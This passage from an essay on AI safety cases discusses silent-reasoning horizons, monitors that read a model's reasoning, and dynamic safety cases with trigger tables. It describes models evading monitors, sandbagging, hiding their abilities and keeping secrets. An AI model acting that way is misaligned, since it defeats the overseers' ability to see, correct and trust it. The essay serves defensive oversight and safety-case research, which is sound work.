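Greenblatt's own estimate for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 minutes, and he found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. His human times are less reliable than METR's because he got them by asking a model how long a typical competitor would take. Tests of this kind can also overstate ability if their problems leak into a model's training data. Anthropic concluded that this had happened with a 2025 mathematics competition on which Opus 4.6 did very well without written reasoning, even though most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. The 2.4- and 3.3-minute figures come from problems that had not leaked.

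### Why silent reasoning is closer to covert ability

A monitor can catch a complicated plan if the model has to write it down. In experiments where a model tried to mislead a monitor about what it was working on, METR found that monitors that could read the model's reasoning were highly effective, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading them. The horizon without written reasoning is meant to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything such a monitor could read.

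Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the ordinary horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, while the horizon without written reasoning did not change. If both models have to write down any plan that would take a person more than a few minutes to work out, the newer one is better at its job but not much better at planning silently. A company that tracked only the ordinary horizon would have concluded that the danger had more than doubled.

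There is less public information about newer models. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's horizon in maths was "much higher" with written reasoning than without, but gave no figures and removed material from this part of the public report. It also disclosed that a technical error gave the software that scored the model access to its reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. Rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to leave things out. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview, but thought it could plausibly have improved the model's ability to reason silently or keep secrets.

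Silent reasoning is only part of what a model needs to act covertly. Solving a maths problem without writing out the steps is a different skill from judging which change two tired engineers will overlook. The model must also be able to keep secrets. Anthropic notes that some harmful acts, such as subtle sandbagging, may not need many steps of reasoning.

Another measure avoids some of these problems by examining how a model is built. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops an idea from Google DeepMind researchers for calculating the longest chain of computation a model can carry out before it has to produce text that people could read. Redwood intends the measure as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do unseen, and wants developers to share information about it. A model cannot sandbag on this measure because the result depends on its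 design, not its behavior. But a design that permits long chains of unseen reasoning does not show that the model has learned to do anything useful with them. The measure is therefore most useful as a warning that the old horizons may not apply to a new kind of model.

### Nobody knows the dangerous level

The company can now fill in three of the four inputs, at least for an older model. For Opus 4.6, M is about 3.3 minutes and D is about nine months. If the company sets e at 2, only T is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can silently do reasoning that takes a person 30 minutes. The time left is then 9 × log₂(30/6.6), or nearly 20 months. If the dangerous level is 10 minutes, the time left is between five and six months, and a company that needs six months to prepare its safeguards should already have started.

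No published experiment shows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether either is close. To find out, researchers would have to give models with different silent horizons the same harmful task in a simulation, under the same monitor, and see at what horizon the models began to succeed unnoticed too often. They would need separate answers for harms that take different amounts of planning.

The answer would also depend on the monitor. METR found that models with longer time horizons are better both at evading monitors and at being monitors. If the company upgrades its monitor whenever it upgrades its agent, T may rise along with M, and the argument could hold for much longer than the formula implies. If it keeps an old, cheap monitor, T stays the same. METR wants to find out how much weaker than the agent a monitor can safely be, which would help considerably in establishing T.

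### Attaching a trigger to every claim

A safety argument can fail in ways that a date calculated from one measurement does not account for. For example, the engineers might stop reading the changes, or researchers might find a way to get much better performance from the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case include an explanation of what observations would invalidate it, which DeepMind's case lacked.

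Cârlan and colleagues had already proposed a way to do this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They adapted it from work on self-driving cars, whose makers also have to keep a safety argument current while the product changes. The developer writes its argument as a set of linked claims and attaches one or more measurable indicators to each. When an indicator crosses a preset limit, software flags that claim and every claim that depends on it for people to review. The paper illustrates the method with a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

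For the overnight agent, one claim might be that the engineers would notice a harmful change. The indicator could be the average time they spend on each change, and an average below one minute would trigger a review of the safety case. Another claim might be that the agent cannot plan such a change without writing out its reasoning. The indicator would then be its horizon without written reasoning.

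No leading developer appears to have published a complete dynamic safety case. The closest is probably a table in Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6, which paired the claims in its argument with findings that would cast doubt on them. It included these:

| Claim | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| Tests of deception are good enough to detect a model that could fool an audit. | A new method more than halves the model's failure rate on a sabotage test. |
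| The safeguards outside the model still work. | A new model scores above 60 per cent on SHADE-Arena. |
| The model is not hiding its abilities. | Scores on risky tasks peak early in training and then slowly fall, with no innocent explanation. |
| People can see what the model does. | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour in a sensitive setting. |
| Progress is gradual. | Training for a new model includes at least five times as much reinforcement learning as for the last one. |

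These triggers are much more specific than most developers' thresholds, and they cover people and procedures as well as test scores. They are also mostly judgements. Anthropic gave no reason for setting the limit on SHADE-Arena at 60 per cent rather than 40. Somebody also has to notice that a trigger has been met and decide to act.

At least one trigger seems to have been met quickly. Anthropic had said that its argument would be in doubt if a new model's reasoning improved by as much as three months of progress at the early-2025 rate. Mythos Preview arrived two months later and was by most accounts a much larger improvement. Anthropic wrote a new assessment, as the table implied it should. But the April assessment replaced the table with a statement that many findings could make key parts of the argument inapplicable to a future model, which is true but too general for an outsider to check.

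### Can one number stand for so much?

An obvious objection is that a single value of T, in hours or minutes, can't capture how dangerous a system is. That depends on its mix of abilities, what people let it access, and who is watching. An agent that can manage only an hour's tampering but has permission to delete the backups may be more dangerous than one that can manage eight hours but lacks that permission.

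Even a single model's abilities do not all improve at the same rate. Mowshowitz compared two results for Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. On the company's index of general benchmarks, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he reckons is about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, lower than the older Mythos Preview's 54.8 per cent. Judged by the index alone, an argument about Model 2 would expire only about a month sooner. Anyone calculating an expiry date has to choose between such measures, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to choose the one that shows slower progress.

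The best reply is that the company only needs the number to decide when to look again, not to describe the danger. A use-by date on milk is useful even though it doesn't measure bacteria, as long as everyone knows that it only applies if the milk is kept in a fridge. Likewise, the company can calculate its expiry date for a fixed set of permissions, monitors and reviewers, and treat the argument as expired as soon as any of them changes. If several abilities matter, it can calculate a date for each and use the earliest.

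This reply works fairly well for deciding when to test again or start building safeguards. It is much weaker grounds for calling an agent safe until the date arrives, because two abilities might become dangerous together before either reaches its own limit, and an ability that nobody measures has no date. When harm requires almost no skill, as when one careless change could wipe out the billing records, T is already below what the agent can do, and the formula gives a time left of zero or less. Better testing won't lengthen that time, so the company should remove the agent's permission to make that change.
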